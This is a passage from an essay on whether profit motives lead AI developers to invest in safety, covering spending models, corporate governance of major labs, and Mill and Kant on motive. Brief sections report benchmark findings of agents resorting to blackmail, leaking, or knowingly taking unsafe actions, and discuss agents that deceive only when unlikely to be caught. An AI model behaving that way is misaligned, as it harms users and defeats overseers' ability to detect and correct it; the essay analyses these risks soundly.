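| 25% | $4.0m | $2.25m | $20m | $10m |
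| 1% | $0 | $0.25m | $100m | $50m |

The firm that bears a quarter of the harm cuts its safety budget by almost half, yet its product causes half as much harm as before. The firm that bears 1% of the harm starts doing some safety work because it has become cheap enough. So if a company cuts its safety budget, that doesn't prove a charity wasted its money.

It is uncertain how companies respond when a charity publishes useful safety research. A company that already hires every good safety researcher it can find may not cut its safety budget at all.

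### When safety pays for itself

Some research makes an AI system safer and also raises its developer's profit within a year or so. People call this an "alignment windfall", the opposite of an alignment tax. If $10m of safety work brings in $12m of extra sales, even a company that bears none of the harm from its products has a financial reason to fund it.

Training on human feedback is the best example so far. Another possible example is making an AI system break a long task into small steps that a person can check. This should appeal to customers who need to trust the result, such as doctors reviewing medical studies, and it makes the system easier to supervise.

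Companies can only choose from the methods they know about. Many start-ups plan just a few months ahead, and a company that discovers a profitable method has reason to keep it secret. Universities and charities can try ideas with no obvious use and publish what they learn. Companies can also do this early work themselves, as researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did with human feedback, although OpenAI was still a non-profit at the time. Once a method is clearly profitable, further outside funding is much more likely to replace money that companies would have spent anyway.

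Investors also hope to profit from AI safety. Geoff Ralston runs a fund that backs companies selling safety products, such as insurance standards for AI agents and defences against hackers. In *How profits can drive AI safety*, he compares these companies to the cybersecurity industry, which he values at $300 billion and credits with making people confident enough to do business online. He has a financial interest in the argument, but the comparison is reasonable for dangers that customers will pay to avoid.

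Safety work that helps firms make money can also make AI more dangerous overall. Training chatbots with human feedback made them easier to sell, which attracted money to the race between developers. Ren and colleagues warned against research that improves safety scores mainly by making models more capable, because a more capable model can also do more harm if misused.

### Whether customers will pay for the hard part

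Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, has asked whether commercial demand for obedient agents will be enough to get the hard problems of alignment solved. If so, charities and governments could leave much of that research to the market.

There is a good case that companies will fund research on making AI agents honest and supervising their work. A business can't leave an agent to work alone for a week if the agent might lie about what it has done, and checking every step would take so long that the business might as well do the work itself. Supervising a system whose work people cannot easily check used to be a rather abstract research problem, but companies now need to solve it to sell their products. Delaney and colleagues predicted in 2024 that developers would do more research on honesty, and more on power-seeking if systems began to show it.

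However, an obedient agent will still help a fraudster, and an agent can do its job well but behave badly. Among the models from 2024 and 2025 that Wang and colleagues tested, those with higher scores for general and scientific knowledge tended to do better at customer-service tasks for a shop, the kind of work a customer would pay for (a correlation of 0.60), but worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional situations (a correlation of −0.44).

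That second result weakened when Wang and colleagues expanded the comparison to 40 models. The correlation fell to −0.16, which is too close to zero to show much. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 40 benchmarks and found preliminary evidence from several of them that more capable models misbehave more or are easier to manipulate. It also reported that agents often identify an action as unsafe and take it anyway, and that instructions to behave safely reduced unsafe actions by only 5–10%.

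Whether firms fund work on the worst problems depends largely on whether those problems first appear in a mild form during ordinary work, where customers will notice and complain. If an agent only deceives people when it is unlikely to get caught, complaints won't reveal the problem. A developer could make the problem worse by training away the lies that customers notice, since the agent might learn to lie more convincingly.

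Even Ralston doubts that profit alone can deal with the most serious dangers, including AI systems that threaten human survival because they pursue the wrong goals. He wants public investment, international cooperation and sustained alignment research to address these dangers.

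## Owners, investors and staff

Ralston wants public money spent on the dangers that profit alone cannot deal with, but a company can also spend its own money on them if the people in control want it to. Whether they do depends on their values and on how they make their money. Someone with $20 billion in a company's shares has more to lose from a delayed release than a colleague on a fixed salary.

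### Profit within the rules

In *The Social Responsibility of Business Is to Increase Its Profits* (1970), the American economist Milton Friedman argued that executives work for a company's owners, who generally want to make as much money as they can within the law and ordinary ethical custom. In his view, an executive who cuts pollution further than the law requires or the company's interests justify is spending the owners' money on a cause they did not choose. He compared this to a tax that nobody voted for, and argued that owners who care about the cause can donate their own dividends.

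This argument depends heavily on good rules. An executive who follows Friedman will take too little care if the law makes the company pay for only part of the harm it does to strangers. Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated, thinks good intentions will not make up for weak laws. In *Confronting AI's Ethical Mirror Test* (2025), he argues that executives who want to behave well give way when shareholders demand that they keep up with less scrupulous rivals. He wants binding regulation and a legal duty for directors to consider everyone the company affects.

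In *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales challenged Friedman while accepting his premise that companies should serve their shareholders. They agreed that a company is no better than its shareholders at giving money to a school. But a company can often avoid doing harm much more cheaply than its shareholders can undo it. A shop that sells high-capacity magazines for guns can stop selling them, whereas shareholders worried about mass shootings could spend all their dividends trying to prevent them and achieve very little.

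Suppose a developer can spend $10m to stop its model from helping with cyberattacks that would cost strangers $50m. A shareholder who owns 0.01% of the company would bear $1,000 of that expense. If she values preventing a dollar of harm to strangers at only a tenth of a cent of her own money, preventing the attacks is worth $50,000 to her. She would vote for the precaution, even though it lowers the value of her shares.

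Hart and Zingales therefore wanted companies to let shareholders vote on such questions. They also saw how a takeover could make a company less ethical. A bidder who plans to drop the precaution can offer slightly more than the current share price, and each small shareholder may sell because one person's refusal would hardly affect the result.

### Giving up some of the reward

Edward Glaeser and Andrei Shleifer's *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (2001) explains why even a fairly selfish founder might set up a nonprofit. In their model, customers pay before they can judge quality, so the founder can cut corners afterwards. The founder of a nonprofit can spend the savings only on perks such as a nicer office, which are worth less to the founder than cash.

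Suppose cutting a corner would save $100, and the founder would feel as bad about it as about losing $60. She would do it in an ordinary firm, but not in a nonprofit where $100 is worth only $50 to her. Customers who understand this will pay the nonprofit more, and if they pay enough, the founder is better off running a nonprofit even though each dollar it earns is worth less to her.

The model fits AI safety imperfectly. Customers pay extra for quality they will enjoy themselves, so they have little reason to pay for a promise to protect strangers. The promise also works only while the people making decisions can't take the profits, so a nonprofit parent weakens the profit incentive much less if the managers and engineers below it own shares.

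A stronger profit motive is most dangerous where safety doesn't increase profits. *Owner Incentives and Performance in Healthcare* (Atul Gupta, Sabrina Howell and colleagues, 2024) studies American nursing homes bought by private equity funds, which have an unusually strong incentive to raise profits quickly. It estimates that the change of owner increased deaths among short-stay patients by about 11%, and finds that nurse staffing fell. Hausman found no such deterioration at nuclear reactors, but a reactor's owner loses money whenever the plant stops, while a nursing home can often neglect a patient without losing any income.

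### OpenAI's foundation

OpenAI began as a nonprofit and in 2019 added a business that limited investors' returns. In October 2025, it turned that business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects.

Under the first plan, the nonprofit would have done charitable work in fields such as health care and education while the new company ran the business, according to a November 2025 review by Not For Private Gain, a coalition critical of the restructuring. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, negotiated a different arrangement. Only the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, can appoint or remove the company's directors, according to a legal summary on Mondaq. The foundation also has a safety committee that can halt the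 release of a model.

In a later review, Not For Private Gain (2026) counted 20 concessions by OpenAI. The coalition thought the most important was the agreement's requirement that directors consider only the company's mission when they decide on safety and security. That mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The law on public benefit corporations would otherwise let directors weigh it against profit.

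However, nine of the foundation's 11 directors were also directors of the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners. To overrule the company's board, those nine would have to overrule a board they also sit on. The other two are Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, and Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 research on human feedback. Christiano joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for adding a second director who was not on the company's board.

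The two attorneys general can go to court if OpenAI breaks its agreements with them. Delaware law also lets shareholders who together own 2% of a public benefit corporation sue its directors for failing to balance the three interests. Members of the public have no such right and can sue over a reckless decision only after it injures them.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since 2021. Its stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. When it listed its shares in November 2026, it divided them into five classes, which NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* describes:

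| Class | Main holders | Voting power |
|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One vote per share, together 49.9% on general matters |
| F | The seven founders, jointly | 50.1% on general matters |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the board |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Votes on a few matters |
| N | Business partners, such as Google and Amazon | Generally none |

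The Trust is the main outside check. Its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They can't dismiss the chief executive themselves, but they can replace most of the directors, who can. However, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's prospectus, Zvi Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees could overrule the Trust by acting together. He also thought the Trust looked like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

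The founders control most other votes, and two of them are the chief executive and the president. Each founder has one vote on how to use the special share, so Dario Amodei cannot control it alone. According to Libnanews' *Anthropic*, the share begins a long transition towards expiry if fewer than three eligible founders remain for 90 days in a row. Until then, the public has much less protection from the managers than the managers have from shareholders.

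Now that Anthropic is listed, shareholders who together own at least $2m of its stock, or about 24,000 shares at the original price of $83, can sue over the balancing duty. They would find it hard to win, because Delaware courts accept a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not act irrationally. That standard protects directors whether they delay a model for safety or release one early.

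### Google DeepMind inside Alphabet

Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, a listed company with no special duty to the public. DeepMind's founders sold their company to Google in 2014 and spent years asking for more independence, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to *The Wall Street Journal*. Alphabet's management can overrule DeepMind's founders for any legitimate business reason. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held most of Alphabet's shareholder votes, so they could overrule management.

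Alphabet's directors can choose caution if they believe it serves the company in the long run, and courts rarely second-guess such judgements. Shareholders can also sue directors who ignore a serious danger. After two crashes of Boeing's 737 Max, shareholders sued the company's directors and settled for $237.5m. The directors' insurers paid, and the money went to Boeing rather than to the victims' families.

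### Whether the structures bind

In *Public Good or Private Gain?* (2026), law professor Maroussia Lévesque compared the three companies for the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry. She observed that all three start from the view that AI matters too much to leave to ordinary corporate incentives. She concluded that, despite their different structures, they all resolve any tension in favour of financial interest. She argued that this is because AI is so expensive to develop that companies must keep attracting investors, whatever commitments their charters contain.

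OpenAI argues that commercial success serves its mission, because the foundation owns a large part of the company and can spend the proceeds on charity. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic called AI capability and safety "mutually reinforcing" at the company and described its founders as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. But if capability and safety always reinforced each other, the founders would not need to protect the mission from shareholders.

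Lévesque is right about the direction of the pressure, but her conclusion is too broad. OpenAI paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in, which is hard to explain by financial interest alone. It also spent months trying to end the nonprofit's control of the business, which it would have had little reason to do if that control could never have cost investors anything.

### Investors and the cost of delay

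Anthropic sold 980 million shares in its public offering, which raised about $81 billion. It had warned buyers that its structure might lead it to make choices that conflict with its "short, medium or long-term financial interests", The Straits Times reported. It also told them that it could not guarantee that it would achieve its purpose, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

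Such warnings help protect Anthropic legally, because a shareholder who knew that the company might put safety first will find it harder to claim later that it misled investors. They also give Anthropic more room to delay a model, but do not commit it to doing so. Mowshowitz thought the prospectus played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to pay for safety. The prospectus also described a plan to use AI to improve AI, and the company expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails.

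Anthropic priced its shares above the range it first set, and they opened 34% higher still, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that some investors might pay less for a company with a public purpose, but investors evidently were not very worried about the structure. They may have trusted the founders or doubted that the mission would ever cost them much money.

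Long contracts make delay more expensive. Anthropic has agreed to spend $252 billion on computing from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, whether or not it uses the computing, according to figures from *The Wall Street Journal* that Mowshowitz quotes. Even over ten years, that averages about $69 million a day. If Anthropic paused, it would lose sales and still owe this money, whereas a company that could stop renting computers would save some of its costs. Anthropic could afford a short pause, though, since it held about $131 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June.

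Some investors have a reason to want more caution than the company does. An index fund owns shares in most large listed companies, so if a hasty release earned Anthropic $1 billion but cost the other companies $5 billion, a typical fund would lose money. Khaleej Times cited an estimate that such funds would buy up to 30% of the shares on offer by the end of the year. Hart and Zingales would like shareholders of this kind to vote on safety, but the founders can outvote all of them.

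OpenAI has taken longer to list. In September, it ruled out a 2026 listing, and *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (The National, 2026) reported that it was putting safety first. Its losses were another reason to wait. By November, its president, Greg Brockman, expected it to be ready to list in 2027, according to *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (TechCentral.ie).

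A stock market listing could lead OpenAI to seek changes to the foundation's powers. Jesse Fried, a Harvard law professor, told Fortune (2026) that if the structure made it hard for OpenAI to list at a reasonable valuation, he would not be surprised to see the company ask the attorneys general to change their agreement.

### Staff who own shares

Good AI researchers are scarce, and a company that loses them may fall behind, especially if they join a competitor. Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month.

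Employees can also protest without leaving. In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter against a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. Its staff had changed the company's decision even though its charter contained no public mission. However, Google dropped the ban in 2025.

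The July 2026 statement "Pacing the Frontier" put the same pressure on several companies at once, which made it harder for any of them to dismiss the signatories as disloyal. Amodei called for a slowdown that September, but one of his reasons was the break-in at Hugging Face, so nobody can say how much the staff influenced him.

Owning shares, however, gives employees a financial interest in the company's commercial success. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, almost all of the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned. Many sincerely supported him, but they also owned valuable stock, and his dismissal endangered a planned sale of employees' shares. Altman returned within five days. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI's Mistakes* describes the combined pressure from staff, Microsoft and other investors.

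Shares can also keep former employees quiet. In 2024, journalists found that OpenAI's exit documents allowed the company to cancel the shares of people who refused to promise never to criticise it. Altman apologised, and OpenAI dropped the terms.

An employee who owns shares has some reason to prevent accidents, because a scandal would lower the value of those shares. But the shares lose value only if the accident costs the company money. If the company bears 10% of the harm, its employees' shares give them no reason to worry about the other 90%.

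Giving shares away weakens this incentive. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, each of Anthropic's founders held about 240 million shares after the offering, worth about $20 billion at the offering price. If a delay lowered the price by 1%, each would lose about $200 million on paper. But the founders have pledged 80% of their shares to charity, so only about $40 million of each founder's loss would be on shares they plan to keep. The pledge is the closest thing at Anthropic to Glaeser and Shleifer's weaker reward, though a founder may also want a high share price for the charities' sake.

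According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's employees get their special votes almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged to charity. This gives more power to those who keep less of the money for themselves. It also means that most of the people who can help the founders overrule the Trust are the founders' employees.

### Whether structure has changed a safety decision

OpenAI's nonprofit board used its strongest power in 2023 when it dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but the dismissal is poor evidence about safety. The directors said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them. A law firm that later reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI concluded that concerns about product safety had not caused it. Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed him, said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, which would have left it no chance to stop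 the release.

In February 2026, Anthropic's structure did not prevent the company from giving up its promise to pause. Its policy required the board to approve such changes after consulting the Trust. The trustees may have found the company's reasons convincing, as some outside experts eventually did, or they may have objected and failed to persuade the board.

The clearest effect so far is on OpenAI's restructuring. The attorneys general could bargain with the company only because a charity controlled it, and they used this leverage to keep the charity in control and to make directors put the mission first on safety. They would not have had this leverage over Alphabet, which no charity controls. The terms changed the rules for later decisions but did not themselves change a particular decision.

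Even if one of these companies made a cautious decision, it would be hard to tell whether its structure was the reason. Founders who worry about safety are more likely to choose an unusual structure, and they might have made the same decision in an ordinary company. Better evidence would come from a case where the managers wanted to release a model and the foundation or the Trust stopped them. The California attorney general is investigating the Hugging Face break-in and could ask whether OpenAI's directors considered only the mission when they oversaw the tests that led to it.

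## Whether a good outcome needs a good motive

If a company holds back a dangerous model, the people it might have hurt are just as safe whether the directors acted from conscience or from fear of a lawsuit. Most of us would still think better of directors who acted from conscience. Mill thought both reactions made sense, because we can judge an act separately from the person who does it.

### The drowning man

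In the second chapter of *Utilitarianism*, Mill answered critics who thought his ethics too demanding. Utilitarians judge conduct by its effect on everyone's happiness, and the critics took this to mean that people should always act from a wish to benefit society. Mill replied that they had confused a rule with a motive. Ethics defines people's duties, he argued, but no ethical system requires duty to be their only motive. He estimated that people do 99 out of 100 actions for other reasons, and are right to, as long as the actions break no moral rule.

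Mill gave the example of a man who saves someone from drowning. The man does what is morally right, whether he acts from duty or in the hope of payment. A good motive cannot excuse a wrong act either. Mill wrote that someone who betrays a friend's trust commits a crime, even if he does it to serve another friend to whom he owes more. In Mill's view, the motive affects how much we should admire the person.

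By this standard, a developer does right when it repairs a dangerous fault only because customers would otherwise leave.

### The tyrant's rescue

The clergyman John Llewelyn Davies objected with his own example. A tyrant's enemy jumps into the sea to escape him, and the tyrant pulls the man out to torture him. Davies doubted that anyone could call this rescue morally right.

In a footnote added in 1864, Mill answered that Davies had confused motive with intention. The intention is what a person means to do, and the motive is the feeling that makes him want to do it. The tyrant means to torture the man, and pulling him out of the water is only the first step. His act therefore differs from an ordinary rescuer's and is far worse than leaving the man to drown.

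Mill concluded that the morality of an act depends entirely on the intention. The motive doesn't change the act's morality "when it makes no difference in the act". But the motive greatly affects our opinion of the person, especially if it reveals a habit of mind likely to lead to useful or harmful actions.

*Mill's Puzzling Footnote* (2000) discusses several possible readings of the footnote. One difficulty in interpreting it is deciding where an intention ends. If the tyrant's later plans are part of his act, then the paid rescuer's plan to collect his money is part of his. This does not weaken Mill's argument, because collecting a reward harms nobody, but we may need to know what people plan to do next before we can judge what they are doing now. For example, a developer might make its early models very safe to win customers, and plan to drop the expensive safeguards once those customers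 depend on it. The early customers get a safe product, but on this reading the safety work is the first step of a bad plan.

Failed plans are another difficulty for Mill's view. If the tyrant saves his enemy from drowning in order to torture him, but the enemy escapes before the torture starts, the rescue has left the enemy better off. Mill would apparently still have to condemn it. So in his view, almost any motive or intention can lead to a good outcome, but an act is right only if the person intended something acceptable.

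### Being safe and looking safe

Suppose two developers both care only about money. One expects its customers to discover any serious fault, so it tries to make its model safe. The other expects customers to look only at published test scores, so it tries to raise the scores. Their motive is the same, but the first intends to prevent harm and the second intends only to appear to. Mill's argument supports only the first developer, even if training for the test happens to make the second's model a little safer.

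The difference would show if employees at each company found a dangerous fault that the public tests miss. The first developer would keep working because it would have failed at what it was trying to do, while the second would lack that reason to continue because it would already have what it wanted.

Whether a profit-seeking company aims at real safety or only the appearance of it depends largely on what other people can check. When buyers, courts and regulators can tell a safe product from one that only looks safe, the company has to aim at real safety to make money. When they can't, aiming at appearances is cheaper. A charge of safetywashing, Ren and colleagues' term for passing off general improvement as progress on safety, is therefore more serious than a charge of greed, because a greedy company may still aim at real safety. A company with good intentions can make the same mistake if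 it believes that a poor benchmark measures safety, and it then needs a better benchmark.

### Kant's shopkeeper

The best-known argument that good results do not prove a good motive comes from the German philosopher Immanuel Kant. *Primary texts for Kantian ethics* reprints his example of a shopkeeper who, as duty requires, charges inexperienced customers, even children, the same prices as everyone else. But where customers can easily shop elsewhere, he may do this only to keep their business, so his fair prices do not show that he acts on principles of honesty.

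The philosopher David Velleman contrasts two shopkeepers. One gives correct change because he wants to attract more customers. The other would rather cheat them and refrains only because cheating is wrong. Kant thought only the second man's honesty had moral worth.

Mill and Kant disagree less than this suggests. Kant did not think the first shopkeeper should have charged more, or that he had wronged anyone. Both would say he did the right thing and that his motive earned him no particular credit. They differ over which motives deserve credit. Kant gave it only for acts done from duty, so a man who helps people because he enjoys making them happy gets none. Mill valued kindness largely because kind people tend to do good, whereas Kant thought a good will would keep its full value even if it achieved nothing.

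The two views can be combined. Arpaly (2002), in *Moral Worth*, points out that someone can believe giving to charity is good because it makes people happier, and still think that a donor who wants this result deserves more praise than one who is thinking about his taxes. She also argues that the shopkeeper's honesty seems accidental because his reason for charging fair prices has nothing to do with what makes fair prices right. The unreliability of the profit motive does not explain this, since his honesty would still seem accidental in a world where an invisible hand made the pursuit of profit reliably lead to right actions.

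Arpaly is persuasive about praise. But someone who might be hurt by an AI system has more urgent concerns than whom to praise. He would have nothing to fear from the company's greed in her imaginary world, but in the real one he needs to know how reliably the profit motive leads companies to act well. Kant worried about reliability too, and warned in the preface to the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* that people with motives other than duty would do what duty requires only by luck, and would often fail to.

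### Whether a company can have a motive

Mill defined a motive as a feeling. Companies have plans but not feelings, so it is easier to say what a company intends than why. *Why Imperfect Actors Still Move Technology Forward*, an essay from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, objects that critics treat AI companies like people and assume that a company which behaved badly in the past cannot sincerely want better standards now. It recommends judging the intent and the impact of each action separately, and rewarding good results even when the company is mainly helping itself.

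Christian List and Philip Pettit gave a fuller account in *Group Agency* (2011). They argued that a group can be an agent in its own right if it forms views about the world and acts on them to pursue its aims. None of this requires feelings. They also showed that a group's views can differ from those of its members, which makes it hard to treat the group as only a collection of individuals.

For example, suppose a company's rule is to release a model if its safety tests were thorough and the model passed them. Three directors disagree about the facts:

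| | Were the tests thorough? | Did the model pass? | Should the company release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the directors vote directly on whether to release the model, they decide against it by two votes to one. If they vote on the two factual questions and apply the rule, they release it. Even an outsider who knew every director's opinion would need to know the voting procedure to predict the company's decision.

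A company's behavior can differ from what its employees' motives would suggest. Every engineer may care about public safety, but if bonuses depend on release dates and nobody below the chief executive can stop a launch, the company may behave as if only sales mattered. Strict procedures could also make a company careful even if most of its staff were indifferent to safety.

For practical purposes, we can say that a company cares about preventing harm to strangers for its own sake if it would pay to prevent such harm even when the harm would never cost it anything. This is a claim about how the company makes decisions, so it can be true even if groups have no minds and, as some philosophers would say, only the directors and employees have motives.

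### When safety stops paying

Motives matter even to someone interested only in results, mainly because they affect what happens when incentives change. In *The Robust Demands of the Good* (2015), Pettit argued more generally that some benefits depend on what people would do in circumstances that may never arise. Friendship, for example, requires that a friend would help you even if it became inconvenient, whether or not it ever does.

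The spending model from the first section shows how much this can matter. Suppose one firm cares only about profit, while another also counts 24% of the harm for its own sake. When both firms bear 25% of the harm, the second gives the harm a total weight of 49% and, by the same formula, spends $6m. If a change in the law then reduces each firm's share to 1%, the second firm's total weight falls to 25%, and it spends $4m.

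| Firm | Share of harm borne | Safety spending | Expected harm | Total cost to society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about profit | 25% | $4m | $20.0m | $24.0m |
| Also counts 24% for its own sake | 25% | $6m | $14.3m | $20.3m |
| Cares only about profit | 1% | $0 | $100.0m | $100.0m |
| Also counts 24% for its own sake | 1% | $4m | $20.0m | $24.0m |

The second firm's better motive saves society less than $4m while both firms bear a quarter of the harm, and $76m after the change. If the change had a 10% chance of happening, the better motive would be worth about $11m on average, mostly because of what it would save after the change. Someone who looked at the two firms only before the change could reasonably conclude that motives hardly mattered.

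Even a little concern helps when the law fails completely. A firm that bears 1% of the harm and counts another 1% out of concern spends about $0.4m, which reduces the expected harm from $100m to $71m.

An AI developer's incentives could change in several ways. A legislature might shield developers from lawsuits. A company close to bankruptcy has little left to lose. A developer might also keep its most powerful model for its own use. Customers would then never see the model's faults and could not punish the company for them.

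But the profit motive is reliable in its own way. If the government raises the share back to 25%, the profit-seeking firm will start spending $4m again, and officials can predict this without knowing the directors' characters. No law can require a company to have a conscience, and a new owner may not share the old owner's. A legislator who can fix the incentives should therefore do that first. People who have to live with bad incentives in the meantime have more reason to care who runs the company.

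### When a fine becomes a price

The calculation assumes the second firm keeps caring about 24% of the harm regardless of the law. Some economists think payments and penalties can weaken people's other reasons for behaving well, an effect called crowding out.

The most famous evidence is an experiment at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, reported in *A Fine is a Price* (Gneezy and Rustichini, 2000). When parents came after the four o'clock closing time, a teacher had to stay with their children. For four weeks, the researchers only counted late arrivals. Six centres, chosen at random, then began fining parents who were more than ten minutes late 10 shekels per child (about $2.70), which is what a babysitter would have charged for 30 to 40 minutes. The centres dropped the fine after 12 weeks, and the researchers kept counting for another four.

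| Average late arrivals per centre each week | First 4 weeks | Next 12 weeks | Last 4 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres that introduced a fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres that did not | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

The fine roughly doubled the number of late arrivals, and parents did not go back to their old habits when it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offered two explanations and could not rule out either. One is that parents had felt they were taking advantage of a generous teacher, and the fine turned her extra time into a service they could buy. The other is that parents felt the same about being late but had not known what would happen if they did it too often, and they concluded from the small fine that the consequences would not be serious.

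Both explanations could apply to AI developers. A company that fears an unpredictable reaction to an accident may take less care once it learns that the penalty is small, and a company whose staff thought of a precaution as a duty may start to treat it as an expense.

In the spending model, crowding out can make a weak penalty worse than none. Suppose that the law makes a firm bear 1% of the harm it causes, and the firm voluntarily counts another 24%. A new law raises the legal share to 5%, and the firm stops counting anything beyond what the law requires. The total weight it gives the harm falls from 25% to 5%, so it cuts its safety spending from $4m to $1.2m, and the expected harm rises from $20m to $45m. A law that made the firm bear more than 25% of the harm would increase its spending even if it no longer counted any harm voluntarily. Gneezy and Rustichini also thought that a large enough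 fine would have made parents come on time.

### How common crowding out is

Later research has found the effect in some settings and not in others. In *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019) paid people in advance to do a task. Those who failed to do it kept their payment but left a partner with extra work. In some versions of the experiment, they also had to pay the partner compensation.

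The compensation did not change average performance because two opposite effects offset each other. When people could pay to skip the task, those who tended to care about others did it less often, and more selfish people did it more often. When the money went to the experimenters, so that it looked like a punishment and not a purchase, the people who cared about others became more likely to do the task than before. If developers react the same way, fines paid to the state might preserve their sense of duty better than damages paid to victims. But one laboratory experiment is limited evidence for that conclusion, and victims need the money.

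Most of this evidence is about individuals, but *Does monetary punishment crowd out pro-social motivation* (Holmås, Kjerstad and colleagues, 2008) studied organisations. One large Norwegian hospital fined the owners of long-term care institutions when they were slow to take patients who were ready to leave, and another did not. When boundary changes moved some care providers to the hospital without fines, their delays became shorter, while delays grew among providers moved to the hospital with fines. These providers are closer to companies than parents are, though a public care service may have had more goodwill to lose.

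Other experiments have produced similar results:

- *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation*, or *Incentive Contracts Crowd Out Voluntary Cooperation* (2024) in its discussion-paper form, reports eight laboratory experiments in which incentive contracts could reduce voluntary cooperation even after the incentives had ended.
- *Comparing the effects of non-monetary incentives and monetary incentives* (2024) found that students collected less for charity when they received a small payment than when they received nothing.

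However, fines and payments often work as intended. *The Response to Fines and Probability of Detection* (Bar-Ilan and Sacerdote, 2001) found that drivers ran far fewer red lights when the fine went up. They already knew that running a red light was a punishable offence, so they were unlikely to see a higher fine as permission.

The best evidence against crowding out comes from vaccination. *Financial incentives for vaccination do not have negative unintended consequences* (Schneider, Campos-Mercade et al., 2023) followed about 5,000 people in Sweden. Researchers had offered roughly a fifth of them $24 to get a first dose of a covid vaccine, which increased uptake by 4 percentage points within 30 days. People who received the offer were no less likely than the others to get a second or third dose without payment, felt just as morally obliged to get vaccinated, and trusted the vaccine's providers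 just as much. The study was large enough to rule out even fairly small negative effects.

Surveys can give too gloomy an impression of incentives, because what people say about incentives can be a poor guide to what they do. *Vaccine Incentives Harm Intrinsic Motivation* (2025) asked 513 vaccine-hesitant adults whether they would accept a covid vaccine, and one in seven were willing to have it without payment but declined when asked to consider being paid. Campos-Mercade, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Incentives, Surrogates, and Long-run Vaccination*, offered some of 5,324 Swedes about $20 for a booster. People's stated intentions suggested that the offer would have no effect, but 45% of those offered the money got the booster within 30 days, compared with 32% of those who received no offer. A gap of nearly 9 points remained after 22 months.

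*Payment for ecosystem services and crowding of conservation behavior* (Vorlaufer, Steimanis and Plassenberg, 2025) combined the results of experiments on conservation payments involving 2,894 people who live off natural resources such as forests and fisheries. On average, payments led them to conserve more, and they did not conserve less after the payments stopped, though the researchers had doubts about how well such experiments reflect real life.

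Crowding out is therefore possible but far from inevitable. *When Do Financial Incentives Reduce Intrinsic Motivation*, a review of research on health, notes that the economic studies that find it usually involve a conflict of interest between the parties. A parent who comes late benefits by making the teacher wait, whereas a vaccine also protects the person who gets it. A developer that skips a safety test is more like the parent, because it benefits by putting the public at risk. The risk of crowding out is probably greatest when a small penalty replaces a strong sense of duty, but that is not a good reason to have no penalty.

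Incentives can also divert good intentions without destroying them. IZA World of Labor's *Incentives for prosocial activities* warns that rewarding one good deed may draw effort away from others. A developer that earns a tax credit for one kind of safety test might move its most conscientious engineers from more important work to that test.

### How good motives mislead

A company that sincerely wants to protect the public can still endanger it. Mill considered the objection that utilitarians would excuse themselves from moral rules whenever they felt tempted. He answered that every sensible ethical doctrine recognises conflicting considerations, and so gives people many ways of "cheating our own conscience".

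If the head of an AI company believes that her company is more careful than its rivals, anything that helps it win can seem to serve the public, including a shorter safety test. This belief is unusually convenient because acting on it may also make her extremely rich, and she may not be able to tell how much the prospect of wealth has influenced her.

A developer's belief that only her own team can be trusted can be dangerous even if money has nothing to do with it. In the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take more risks the more they dislike a rival winning. The reason for the dislike doesn't matter in the model, so five teams of idealists who each trust only themselves would run the same risk as five teams that each want to rule the world.

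A company that underestimates the danger will spend too little on safety, even if it has good motives and counts all of the harm. People who are proud of their good intentions may be especially likely to underestimate the danger, because they expect carelessness from others rather than from themselves.

Doing good can make people feel entitled to behave worse afterwards, which psychologists call moral licensing. The economists John List and Fatemeh Momeni found in a field experiment that temporary workers shirked more when their employer gave money to charity. Other researchers have failed to reproduce some of the best-known licensing experiments, so the general effect may be small. Still, people at a company that spends heavily on safety research could easily come to feel entitled to take a few risks.

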